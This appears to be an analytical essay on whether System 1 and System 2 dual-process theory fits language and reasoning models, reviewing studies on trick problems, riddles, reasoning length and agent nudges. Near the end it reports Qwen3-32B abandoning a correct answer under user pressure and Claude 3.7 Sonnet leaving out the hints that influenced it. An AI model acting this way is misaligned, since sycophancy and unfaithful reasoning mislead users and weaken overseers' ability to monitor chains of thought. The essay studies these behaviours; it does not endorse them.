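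The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their steps without being asked. Hagendorff and colleagues blocked this by asking for the shortest possible answer with no explanation. GPT-4 still solved 88 percent of the problems, down from 95 percent, and GPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly.

The second finding matters more than the first because it means that a high score on these problems is not evidence of deliberate reasoning, whether the model is a 2023 chatbot or a 2026 reasoning model. On the usual account, a person has to hold back the tempting answer and work out the right one, but GPT-4 gave the right answer with no visible deliberation.

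Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the ChatGPT models had a "well-developed intuition". To support this, they gave GPT-3 examples with solutions before each problem. Its accuracy rose from 2 to 92 percent on the jacket type after two examples, and from 12 to 92 percent on the doubling type after seven. On the bat-and-ball type, it reached 78 percent after about 30 examples. Each type has a shortcut that a model could pick up from examples, such as subtracting one from the number of days in a doubling problem. If a cave takes 60 days to fill, a model that relied on this shortcut would correctly answer 59 when asked when it is half full, but would also answer 59 when asked when it is a quarter full, although the right answer is 58.

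Another possibility is that the models did the arithmetic. The bat-and-ball problem takes one subtraction and one division, which could easily fit within a network's layers, so a model may not need to write anything down. Written reasoning matters more on harder tasks. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) made DeepSeek-R1 answer immediately and compared these answers with those it gave after reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 56 to 99 percent on counting letters in words, and from 3 to 77 percent on the 2024 AIME. Blocking written reasoning lowers accuracy only slightly on the Cognitive Reflection Test because its problems need few steps.

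### Familiar problems with a changed condition

A famous problem is still recognizable when only its numbers change. A stricter test changes the problem so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 popular riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the days add up without a trick.

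Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9 percent on the original riddles and 50.7 percent on the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5 percent compared with 50.5 percent on the originals. Memory explains at least part of the models' drop. When given the first 40 percent of each original, the models completed up to 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

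So the models and the people made opposite mistakes. A person needs some reflection to think of the horse, but the models gave the clever answer automatically. This makes it risky to sort a model's answers into System 1 and System 2 by how clever they would be in a person. The study doesn't show whether longer reasoning would help, because extended reasoning was off for every model. Even without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to the literal answer on most of the altered riddles.

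*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) tested models, including reasoning models, on school-level problems with subtly changed conditions. The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and of o3-mini at high effort often fell by more than 60 percent, and long reasoning did not seem to help. To test whether the models had treated the changes as misprints and answered the question they assumed was meant, the researchers told them that the problems contained no errors and that they should take the wording literally. This instruction raised Mistral-Large-2's score on the altered problems from 18 to 23 percent, still far below its 62 percent on the originals, so the misprint explanation accounts for little of that model's drop. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

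*BrainBench* (2026) found that longer reasoning had mixed effects on other trick questions. It helped when the answer depended on social context. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and about what a phrase applies to, because the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. People can do this too, but it doesn't fit the popular view that System 2 only corrects System 1.

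In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), the models had to write new Cognitive Reflection Test problems instead of solving existing ones. Each problem needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and had to differ substantially from published examples. When a problem failed, the model explained the failure, wrote advice for itself and tried again with the advice in its prompt. The paper reports systematic failures of reflection on this task. The models were evidently much better at writing advice such as "I should avoid known problems" than at following it.

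### What the test measures in people

Psychologists also dispute how well the Cognitive Reflection Test measures reflection, and *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues, 2026) reviews the objections. According to several studies, much of the variation in scores comes from numerical or other ability. People who have seen the problems before also score higher. In some large studies, the test still predicted other behaviour after repeated exposure. However, a version with altered numbers correlated more strongly with related measures than the original did.

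Weatherhead and colleagues then gave 473 adults four less familiar problems and two written scenarios, including one in which a health influencer contradicts a doctor. People who solved more of the problems were more likely to say they would contact the source of a claim or consult official records, but their decisions did not differ from those of people who solved fewer. Scores on an established four-problem version of the test, adjusted for prior exposure, predicted none of the differences in how people searched for information.

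For models, the objection about numerical ability is stronger, since they can be very good at arithmetic. Hagendorff and colleagues anticipated it by adding 50 questions that need no mathematics but contain a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. A harder problem to fix is that a model's score may not predict its other behaviour as a person's does. Across many people, higher scores correlate with behaviour such as sharing fewer links to misleading sources, but researchers would have to establish such correlations separately for models. We can't conclude from GPT-4's score of 96 percent that it checks claims more carefully than a person who scored 38 percent.

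### A first guess that prolongs the reasoning

Reasoning models can be compared more closely with dual-process theory because researchers can observe both a quick and a slow answer to the same question. Dang and colleagues got quick answers by ending the model's reasoning before it began, repeating this 64 times per question with varied prompts. They then let the model reason normally and measured how far the quick answers were from the final one. In one example, DeepSeek-R1's quick answer for the number of r's in "strawberry" was 2. When allowed to reason, it reached 3, then generated many more tokens rechecking that answer.

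Dang and colleagues divided the questions in each task into two halves by the size of this gap. Across three models and three tasks (counting letters, logic puzzles and the 2024 AIME), the reasoning was 21 to 43 percent longer in the half with the larger gap. Difficulty could cause both a bad guess and long reasoning. But in the cases they examined more closely, the models took about the same number of tokens to reach a first answer whatever the size of the gap, and the extra text came after that answer.

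They also changed the guess directly, in a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained the model on 50 rewordings of a statement about one letter-counting question and then asked it that question. As a control, they trained it on statements about other questions.

| Statements used in training | Average reasoning length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| False, about other questions | 356 tokens | 89.5% |
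| False, about the test question | 455 tokens | 83.4% |
| True, about other questions | 601 tokens | 67.0% |
| True, about the test question | 412 tokens | 76.6% |

Rows can be compared only within each pair, because the true statements were about questions on which the model's guesses had been far off. A false belief made the reasoning 28 percent longer, and a true one made it 31 percent shorter. This is good evidence that the guess affects the reasoning, at least in one model on one simple task.

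A second experiment is less conclusive. When the researchers deleted the question as soon as the model had reached an answer, the rest of its reasoning became 31 to 53 percent shorter, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. They interpret the deletion as removing the source of the guess. But without the question, the model also has nothing to check its answer against, so it might stop sooner even if it had never made a guess.

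The models resemble people in that a conflict between a fast and a slow answer has a measurable effect. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) notes that people often sense a conflict between the tempting answer and the right one, even when they go on to give the tempting one. It compares this feeling to a language model spreading its probability over several competing next steps. But in the textbook account, sensing a conflict prompts a person to start deliberating. These models would have written out their reasoning anyway, and the conflict mainly made them stop later.

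### Reasoning length and human difficulty

If a reasoning model's effort is like a person's, the model should write more about whatever people find harder. Researchers tested this on DeepSeek-R1 with garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted. The test had 114 pairs, each with a garden-path sentence and an easier control, followed by a question about what had happened.

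DeepSeek-R1 typically wrote 200 to 300 more tokens about a garden-path sentence than about its control. It also reasoned at greater length about sentences that people had more often misunderstood, with a rank correlation between length and human accuracy of −0.54 for garden-path sentences and −0.60 for controls. Its reinforcement learning did not specifically target sentence parsing, so this is more surprising than a similar result in mathematics would be. The difference was larger for sentences such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did", which sound acceptable but make no coherent comparison. The model wrote over 1,000 more tokens on average about these than about controls ending in "than boys did".

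DeepSeek-R1 ranked the sentences roughly as people do, but it wrote long analyses even of sentences that needed none. On the controls in this second test, it most often wrote around 1,000 tokens, and sometimes about 3,000, on a sentence that a fluent reader understands immediately. It fell into loops, alternating between the same answers and repeating whole phrases. On one easy control from the garden-path test, it debated at length whether the verb took an object. The harder sentences also produced more repetition, which accounts for part of their extra length.

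Later studies disagree about how general the ranking is. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared reasoning length with human response times on problems that require finding the best explanation. The correlation was highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, even after the researchers controlled for question length, which affects how long people spend reading. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 items built on invented words and found no general match, although o4-mini wrote more about items that took people longer. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), two GPT-OSS models followed human difficulty about equally closely whatever their reasoning budget.

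Even a strong correlation would not show that a model deliberates. A simple program for long division takes more steps on longer numbers, as people do, without deliberating. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* cites a published dispute over an earlier claim that thinking takes similar effort for reasoning models and people. One reply defending the claim argues that a model's reasoning text can account for the effort of human thinking even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. That may well be right, but it also means that a match in length can't show that the text is faithful.

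### Nudges in an online shop

A nudge steers people by making a small change to how a page presents options, without removing any of them. Some psychologists classify nudges by the kind of thinking they rely on. Preselecting a product relies on the automatic tendency to leave things as they are, while information about other customers works only if the shopper takes it in. Under dual-process theory, more reflection should therefore weaken the first kind of nudge and may strengthen the second.

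*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested how nudges affected 3,600 software agents that could read and click through a simulated grocery shop. The agents ran on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, half with reasoning off and half with reasoning set to high. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories, for a total of 21,600 choices. The researchers balanced which product was the target, so agents chose it about half the time without a nudge.

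| Nudge | Chose the target, reasoning off | Chose the target, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Target preselected | 92% | 86% |
| Target shown with the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Both changes go in the predicted direction, and this result is the closest match to dual-process theory among these studies. To check the reasoning setting, the researchers had the models count letters in words, and high reasoning raised accuracy from 80.3 to 99.3 percent. Like other comparisons that switch reasoning on and off, the experiment tests the effect of writing more, not of reinforcement learning.

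The results match dual-process theory less well in individual models, because the theory predicts both effects within one mind and they mostly appear in different models. High reasoning weakened the pull of the preselected product mainly in the larger models. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept that product 84 percent of the time without reasoning and 48 percent with it, about chance. The pull of customer satisfaction grew mainly in the smaller models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, where it rose from 91 to 99 percent. Halimeh and colleagues point out that it may have had no room to grow in the larger models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better-rated product every time at both settings.

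It is also doubtful that the second nudge exposes a bias. The agents had to buy food for a meal with friends without knowing what the friends liked. Choosing the product that other customers were happiest with is sensible in that situation, so an agent that does this 98 percent of the time may just be using the evidence it has. A better test would give a high rating to a product that clearly fails to meet the user's stated needs.

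### Training towards intuitive or analytical answers

In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model to prefer either intuitive or analytical answers. They built a set of 2,000 questions, mostly written by GPT-4o, each with an intuitive and an analytical answer of about the same length. When the question is whether a fasting diet works, for example, the intuitive answer cites celebrities who follow it, while the analytical answer considers evidence and individual health. This was preference training, which doesn't check answers for correctness as RLVR does.

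With direct preference optimization, one of the two training methods they tried, Llama scored as follows:

| Test | Trained towards intuitive | Before training | Trained towards analytical |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 80.8% | 82.5% | 89.9% |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 77.2% | 90.7% | 94.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 77.0% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 72.8% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
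| StrategyQA (common sense) | 68.2% | 67.6% | 60.9% |

Ziabari and colleagues conclude that analytical training works better for arithmetic and intuitive training works better for common sense. The arithmetic result is more striking, because the sample questions they publish are about diets, travel deals and job interviews, and involve no calculation. The advantage of intuitive training on common sense is much smaller. Intuitive training added about one point, and most of the gap on StrategyQA arose because analytical training lowered scores. For Llama, that drop nearly disappeared with the other training method.

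Both results can be explained without two kinds of thinking. The analytically trained models wrote longer final answers, which could account for some of their gains in arithmetic. On common-sense questions, they hedged more and committed to an answer less often, which could have lowered their scores on a test that expects a definite reply. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of training answer in seven proportions, accuracy changed smoothly with the proportion. Training gave each model a fixed style, whereas people can switch styles to suit a problem.

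### Associations and definitions

All these tests compare behaviour, whereas Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, compared how knowledge is organised. Starting from about 12,000 English words, they built a network of free associations, such as "doctor" and "sick", to represent System 1. They represented System 2 with two more networks, one built from definitions and the other from categories. For people, the three networks were distinct enough that merging any of them would lose information, and gender stereotypes were weaker in the System 2 networks. For Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the networks were not all distinct, and there was no consistent link between the type of network and the strength of stereotypes.

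This looks like evidence that the models lack the two kinds of knowledge, but the comparison was uneven. The human associations came from thousands of everyday speakers, while the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database of English. Each model produced all three of its own networks. Some of the difference may therefore come from mixing everyday speakers with a reference work on the human side. Neither model had been trained in long reasoning.

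## How far the System 1 and System 2 analogy holds

When a model responds to a shopping page or a misleading sentence as a person would, this supports the analogy only if dual-process theory predicts that response. The psychologists who defend the theory predict less than many AI researchers assume. They don't hold that slow thinking is always right, and two of the theory's best-known defenders have stopped using the terms System 1 and System 2.

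### The theory as its defenders state it

*Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) distinguishes two types of process. Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning they run whenever something triggers them, and they use little working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Type 2 processes depend heavily on working memory and make hypothetical thinking possible. For example, a person who asks what would happen if a bridge closed has to keep that supposition separate from the belief that the bridge is open. Stanovich calls this separation cognitive decoupling.

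In this version of the theory, every other familiar contrast is only a correlate. Type 2 thinking tends to be slow, conscious, step-by-step and accurate, but none of these features defines it. Evans and Stanovich list as a fallacy the belief that fast processing must be Type 1. They dropped the word "system", which Stanovich had helped to popularise, because it suggests that the two types of thinking come from exactly two systems in the brain. Type 1 processes are a mixed group that includes emotional reactions, unconscious learning and skills that have become automatic through practice.

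Some of their evidence comes from a task in which people judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises. One argument runs: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the premises show only that some cigarettes are not addictive. People accepted arguments of each kind at these rates:

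| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

When people had to answer quickly or remember something else while they reasoned, their answers became less logical and more influenced by belief. If the extra burden had only made the task harder, people should have guessed more, which would have weakened the influence of both logic and belief. Evans and Stanovich take this as a sign of two kinds of process. They also cite brain imaging and the finding that intelligence correlates with logical answers but barely with intuitive ones.

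### Features that do not always go together

Critics have mostly attacked the long list of features. Keren and Schul, in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), questioned the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. They doubted that the features occur together, since a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. Melnikoff and Bargh raised the same objection in 2018.

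Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that the features used to distinguish intuition from deliberation do not always go together. They pointed out that six either-or features can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and that only two of those combinations would occur if the features always went together. They also argued that intuition and deliberation both consist of applying rules.

Evans and Stanovich reply that no theorist had claimed perfect alignment, and that the theory needs only one feature that all Type 2 processes have and no Type 1 process has. They add that two processes can both follow rules and still depend on different mechanisms. These are good replies, but they defend a theory that claims much less. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their article, finds the resulting model similar to the single-process account Evans and Stanovich oppose. *The dual-process turn* (2016) argues that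 the retreat from two systems to two types fails.

Evans and Stanovich's narrower theory is less useful to people who write about language models, because they mostly rely on features that correlate with Type 2 processes but don't define them. They class a model with System 2 because it is slower, writes out steps and scores higher. By Evans and Stanovich's definition, a model could do all three and still lack Type 2 processes.

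### Right answers that come first

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, challenges a different assumption, that only deliberation can produce the right answer to trick problems. Jarrett (2016), in *Contra Kahneman, your mind's fast and intuitive "System One" is capable of logic*, describes four experiments by Bence Bago and De Neys that tested it. In one problem, a study includes 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers, and one participant, L, is strong. Because there are 199 technicians for every boxer, L is more likely to be a boxer only if boxers are more than 199 times as likely as technicians to be strong. The tempting answer, though, is that L is a boxer.

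Participants had to give a first answer at once, in one experiment within three seconds and in another while also remembering a pattern on a grid. They could then think for as long as they liked and answer again. About half the time they were wrong both times, about 30 percent of the time they were right immediately, and only about 10 percent of the time did they correct a wrong first answer. So roughly three quarters of the correct final answers had been correct from the start.

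Deliberation still helps a little. De Neys cites a large study in which time pressure and similar constraints lowered accuracy on a range of such problems from 62 to 52 percent. He concedes that some participants may have deliberated even under a tight deadline, and that the theory gives no threshold at which intuition ends. In replies published with his article, some researchers disputed the evidence for logical intuitions, and others thought the two-part scheme could not be fixed.

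These results make people and models look more alike in one respect. Many people apparently solve trick problems without reflection, as GPT-4 seemed to when it solved most of Hagendorff and colleagues' problems without writing any steps. The crossed-out answers in Frederick's study show that some people correct a first guess, but not that most right answers arise that way.

De Neys suggests that logical intuitions come from practice. After enough exercises with fractions at school, comparing ratios, which once took effort, becomes automatic. Something similar may happen when language models are trained, since the survey by Hu and colleagues describes models that were more often right at the first attempt after learning from text that contained more reflection.

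### The analogy at its strongest

The analogy is most useful as a source of ideas for building systems. *Dual Process Theory for Large Language Models* (Bellini-Leite, 2024) reviews two ways of imitating Type 2 reasoning, chain-of-thought prompting and tree-of-thought. In tree-of-thought, software has a model propose several next steps and follow the most promising. Bellini-Leite suggests that psychology can contribute more methods for reducing invented and unreliable answers, including some from research on thinking dispositions.

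Thinking dispositions are tendencies such as collecting information before deciding and matching confidence to the evidence. Stanovich separates them from cognitive ability because a person may be able to check an answer but not be inclined to. This distinction fits reasoning models well. If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to reason, as Venhoff and colleagues concluded, then it changes the model's dispositions more than its abilities.

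Li and colleagues go further in their survey *From System 1 to System 2*, presenting symbolic logic, tree search and reinforcement learning as System 2 technologies that led to reasoning models when combined with ordinary language models. They also repeat the popular view that System 2 makes decisions more accurate and rational by correcting System 1's biases.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence*, Francesca Rossi and colleagues describe SOFAI, a working system they built with the two-part design. A fast solver proposes an answer to every problem from past experience. A separate "metacognitive" component then decides whether to call a slow solver, based on the answer and the fast solver's confidence and record. The designers don't assume that the slow solver is better, which puts them closer to Evans and Stanovich's view than most AI papers are.

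In one test, SOFAI had to find its way across grids with hidden penalties. Its average penalty was 156, compared with 208 for the slow solver alone and 622 for the fast solver alone, and it took 42 percent of the slow solver's time. Its routes were longer than the slow solver's and it took more time than the fast solver, although the article reports that it beat both on every measure. After about 150 routes, SOFAI used the fast solver more than the slow one, much as people come to rely on a practised skill.

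SOFAI shows that dividing work between a fast solver and a slow one can help. It isn't evidence that a reasoning model divides its work similarly, because Rossi and colleagues built the two solvers and the component that chooses between them as separate parts.

### Which models belong to which system

Researchers who use the analogy don't agree on how to apply it. Li and colleagues classify GPT-4 as System 1 and o1 as System 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) classifies both as System 2 because they produce text one token at a time. *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence* (Riedmiller, 2025) argues that neural networks match System 1 and symbolic programs match System 2, which would put both GPT-4 and o1 in System 1. In a second version of SOFAI, which makes plans, the fast solver is a language model.

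Each classification makes sense for the comparison being made, because GPT-4 is slower than a spam filter but faster than o1. Roitman writes about small models that return a decision in a single pass, such as whether an email is spam. These can answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between half a second and five seconds.

Roitman sensibly concludes that the terms describe a system's computational profile and don't imply that it works like a human mind. Used this way, the analogy is harmless and useful, since an engineer who hears "System 1 model" knows to expect a quick answer that takes little compute. But a label for a computational profile can't support predictions about bias, reflection or reliability. Those predictions require evidence that the system resembles human thinking in more than speed.

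### One network or two

A person has both types of process in one mind, so we should look for both within one model. A single pass through a transformer's layers is autonomous, like a Type 1 process, because the network automatically processes whatever text it receives. Writing out reasoning steps and rereading them is more like a Type 2 process.

But the same weights perform every pass, including those that write the reasoning steps, so the model uses one mechanism repeatedly and has no second one. Evans and Stanovich say that a true dual-process theory implies distinct cognitive and neurological systems, so by their standard this counts against the analogy.

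The objection that a language model has only one mechanism is weaker if the same is true of people. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* treats a person as a network that completes patterns, and deliberation as a learned habit of producing a long chain of thought when several continuations compete. It also explains why a memory task interferes with reasoning. Rehearsing digits keeps interrupting the chain, but the person can still give a short, practised response. One network could therefore produce the selective effects that Evans and Stanovich attribute to two types of process.

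This explanation is attractive, but it assumes that people have something like a language model in their brains, so it can't show that language models think as people do. Evans and Stanovich would point to imaging studies in which areas of the right prefrontal cortex become active when people override a belief. This evidence isn't conclusive, because different parts of a single network can be active on different tasks.

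Evans and Stanovich also distinguish types of process from modes, which are styles of Type 2 thinking that vary by degree. For example, a person can apply the same rules quickly and casually or slowly and carefully. The effort settings on a reasoning model look much more like modes than types. An experiment that raises the setting from low to high therefore compares different amounts of the same activity, and researchers who describe it as a comparison of System 1 and System 2 are claiming more than they tested.

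### Who decides to think longer

Dual-process theorists have trouble explaining what makes a person start to deliberate. The traditional explanation is that System 2 starts working when its answer conflicts with the intuitive one. De Neys points out that this is circular, because System 2 would already have to be working to have an answer. Adding a third system to compare the two answers doesn't help, since it would also need System 2's answer first.

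His solution is that intuition can produce both answers, and that conflict between them starts deliberation. If the two intuitions have strengths I₁ and I₂, each between 0 and 1, a person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Suppose deliberation starts when uncertainty (U) rises above 0.7. If "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9 and "5 cents" a strength of 0.2, U is 0.3 and the person answers "10 cents" without deliberating. If the strengths are 0.6 and 0.5, U is 0.9 and the person thinks further. Deliberation changes the strengths, and it stops when U falls below 0.7 again.

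A typical reasoning model starts writing before it answers because a developer trained it to, and a user or developer can often choose how much it writes. The model mainly affects when the writing stops. This is probably one reason DeepSeek-R1 wrote long analyses of sentences that any fluent reader understands immediately.

Conflict does affect when models stop reasoning. In Dang and colleagues' tests, a quick guess far from the final answer made models reason longer. That fits De Neys's account of how deliberation stops better than his account of how it starts. The probabilities a model gives to competing answers are a natural counterpart to the strengths in his formula. But a model that spreads its probability over two answers doesn't necessarily use that uncertainty to decide anything.

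A developer could add the missing decision, for example with SOFAI's rule, which calls the slow solver only if the expected gain exceeds a penalty for the extra computation. If a quick answer is right 60 percent of the time and 2,000 tokens of reasoning would raise that to 90 percent, the gain is 0.3, so reasoning is worthwhile as long as the penalty is less than 0.15 per thousand tokens on the same scale. Applying this rule requires predicting how much reasoning is likely to help, which is difficult for people too. Evans and Stanovich cite evidence that people rethink an answer less when it feels right, even on tasks where that feeling is unrelated to accuracy.

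### Working memory and supposition

Demand on working memory defines Type 2 thinking, so the analogy needs something in a model that plays the role of working memory. The obvious candidate is the text the model has written so far. But people can hold only about seven items in working memory, and they lose them if they stop paying attention, while a reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens that all stay available word for word. A person working on paper is a closer comparison, though that person still needs working memory to choose the next step.

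In experiments, people reason worse while they are also remembering something else. By contrast, the models that von Recum and colleagues interrupted usually recovered, presumably because their earlier steps were still in the text. However, a single interruption is milder than a second task that continues throughout.

Preventing a model from writing steps is more like giving a person too little time. Doing so made DeepSeek-R1 much worse at competition mathematics but barely hurt GPT-4 on trick problems. The effect is selective, as it is in people, but it separates problems with many steps from problems with few, whereas the human experiments are persuasive because they separate logic from belief.

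Most comparisons leave out hypothetical thinking, the other defining feature. The evidence on it is mixed. Some models gave the remembered answer to an altered problem, a few of them after long reasoning, much like a person whose beliefs interfere with reasoning from a supposition. But the models in von Recum's study usually rejected false statements in their own reasoning.

The task with valid and invalid arguments would be a good direct test of the analogy. Researchers could write new arguments, give them to one model with reasoning on and off, and see whether reasoning reduces mistakes caused by believable conclusions more than other mistakes. If it reduced all kinds of mistakes equally, the result would support an explanation based on longer computation, but not one based on two types of process.

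### Overriding a first answer

In Evans and Stanovich's account, a person who gets a trick problem right has often had to suppress an intuitive answer and replace it. But the people in Bago and De Neys's experiments changed a wrong answer to a right one only about a tenth of the time. Studies of reasoning models have similarly found that written reflection mostly confirms what the model had already concluded. Researchers sometimes present this as a sign that the reflection is hollow, but rarely correcting an answer can't show that a model isn't deliberating unless it shows the same about people.

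People's explanations of their answers are not very reliable either. In one puzzle, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule "If there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The right choice is A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule, but only about 10 percent of people choose it. Many pick A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions them. When asked why, people give reasons based on the logic of the task, and Evans and Stanovich know of no participant who gave a bias of this kind as the reason for a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was similar in that it usually didn't mention the hints that had influenced its answers.

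Models can fail in a less human way. Under pressure from the user, Qwen3-32B sometimes kept the right answer in its reasoning but abandoned it in its reply. In the standard account, the intuitive answer prevails because deliberation never started or never finished, but here the written deliberation had already reached the right answer.

### Effort and giving up

People find mental effort unpleasant and tend to avoid it, which dual-process theorists use to explain why people so often rely on intuition. In *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025), Gorelik applies this idea to the puzzles Apple used to test reasoning models, which wrote less once the puzzles became too hard. Gorelik compares this with experiments from the 1960s in which people's pupils widened as they memorised more digits, up to about six or seven, and then shrank. On this reading, the models sensibly withdrew effort from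 a hopeless task rather than breaking down.

The two curves have the same shape, but so does any curve that rises with difficulty and falls after some limit. The similar numbers are a coincidence, since seven digits are only seven things to remember, while seven disks in the Tower of Hanoi take 127 moves. Gorelik says the behaviour probably comes from learned habits or training constraints rather than conscious control, which is reasonable but leaves little for the psychology to explain.

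A person who gives up on a problem saves time and avoids fatigue, whereas the usual training reward doesn't penalise a model for using more tokens. If another 10,000 tokens would raise the chance of a right answer from 1 to 2 percent, the average reward would rise by 0.01, so a model that simply maximised this reward would keep going. Stopping early would make sense if the developer had penalised length. It could also be a side effect of the length limit, since an answer cut off by the limit normally receives no reward.

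Gorelik treats the idea as a hypothesis and proposes ways to test it, such as checking whether "rest" periods restore a model's performance. A model with fixed weights doesn't tire between requests, because each new conversation starts from the same state. Clearing a long, confused chain of thought might well help, but the benefit would come from removing the text rather than from rest. Comparing a pause that keeps the text with one that clears it would show which explanation is right.

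### What the names assume

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned AI researchers about "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND that programmers gave to parts of a program before anyone had shown that it understood anything. He advised renaming the part G0034 and checking whether it still seemed to understand.

The same exercise works for reasoning models if we replace the name "System 2" with the arbitrary label "G0034". The claim "G0034 writes several thousand more tokens and solves more competition problems" is as well supported as before, but the new label makes it clear that "G0034 keeps the model's biases in check" needs evidence. We should treat words such as "Wait" in a model's output the same way, as Kambhampati and colleagues argue in their position paper.

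Calling a language model "just" a next-token predictor does not settle whether it can reason, because a simple objective can produce complicated abilities. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) criticises people who treat the label as decisive, arguing that by the same logic humans are just "next-child producers", because evolution selected for reproduction. Several respected theories of the human brain also give prediction a central role, and reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning as well as prediction.

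Hussain and colleagues argue that using the word "just" to describe what models do doesn't show that they don't think, but they don't claim that models do think. Their objection doesn't apply to most of the experimental criticism. Researchers who alter a model's line of reasoning and find that its answer stays the same are reporting a specific failure, and Hussain and colleagues explicitly exclude such work from their objection.

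Their argument for equal standards is harder to dismiss. Critics sometimes ask more of models than psychologists ask of people, as when they count rare corrections and inaccurate explanations against models. Hussain and colleagues similarly point out that people also rely on memory in tasks meant to test reasoning. A critic who counts memorised solutions against a model should show how much the model depends on them and why that rules out reasoning.

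A higher standard of faithfulness can still be right for a practical purpose. Some developers hope to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, which requires the text to be more faithful than people's explanations usually are. But a model's failure to meet that standard does not prove that it lacks something people have.

### Which inferences are safe

The least safe inference is that a model will be right if it thinks for longer. Evans and Stanovich reject the same inference about people, and De Neys notes that people also use deliberation to find reasons for an answer they already prefer. *A Theory of Appropriateness* describes experiments on this with data about gun control. Suppose crime fell in 200 of 300 cities that banned guns and in 80 of 100 that didn't. Crime fell in more of the cities with a ban, but at a lower rate, 67 percent compared with 80. People who dislike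 what the rates imply can reason at length to explain them away, and skill with numbers can make that easier. Extra reasoning also led some models from a right answer to a wrong one on trick questions.

Classifying a model as System 2 is also not a safe reason to expect fewer hallucinations or more consistent answers. The definition of Type 2 thinking includes neither, and whether people admit ignorance depends partly on their disposition.

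Some inferences from the analogy hold up, though often for reasons that have little to do with psychology. Written reasoning should help most on problems with many dependent steps, because of the limits on what the network can compute in a single pass. Practice should turn some slow procedures into fast ones, so a quick answer isn't necessarily careless. A model may also be able to check its work without tending to, so it is worth measuring the ability and the tendency separately.

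Evans and Stanovich's distinction between benign and hostile environments may be the most useful idea to borrow. Fast responses work well in benign environments, where familiar cues point to the right answer, but fail in hostile ones, where no practised cue applies or someone else has arranged the cues to exploit fast responses, as supermarkets do with their shelf layouts. A software agent that buys groceries from pages designed to influence it is in a hostile environment. Its scores on ordinary shopping tasks would be a poor guide to its performance there, whether or not it reasons before acting.
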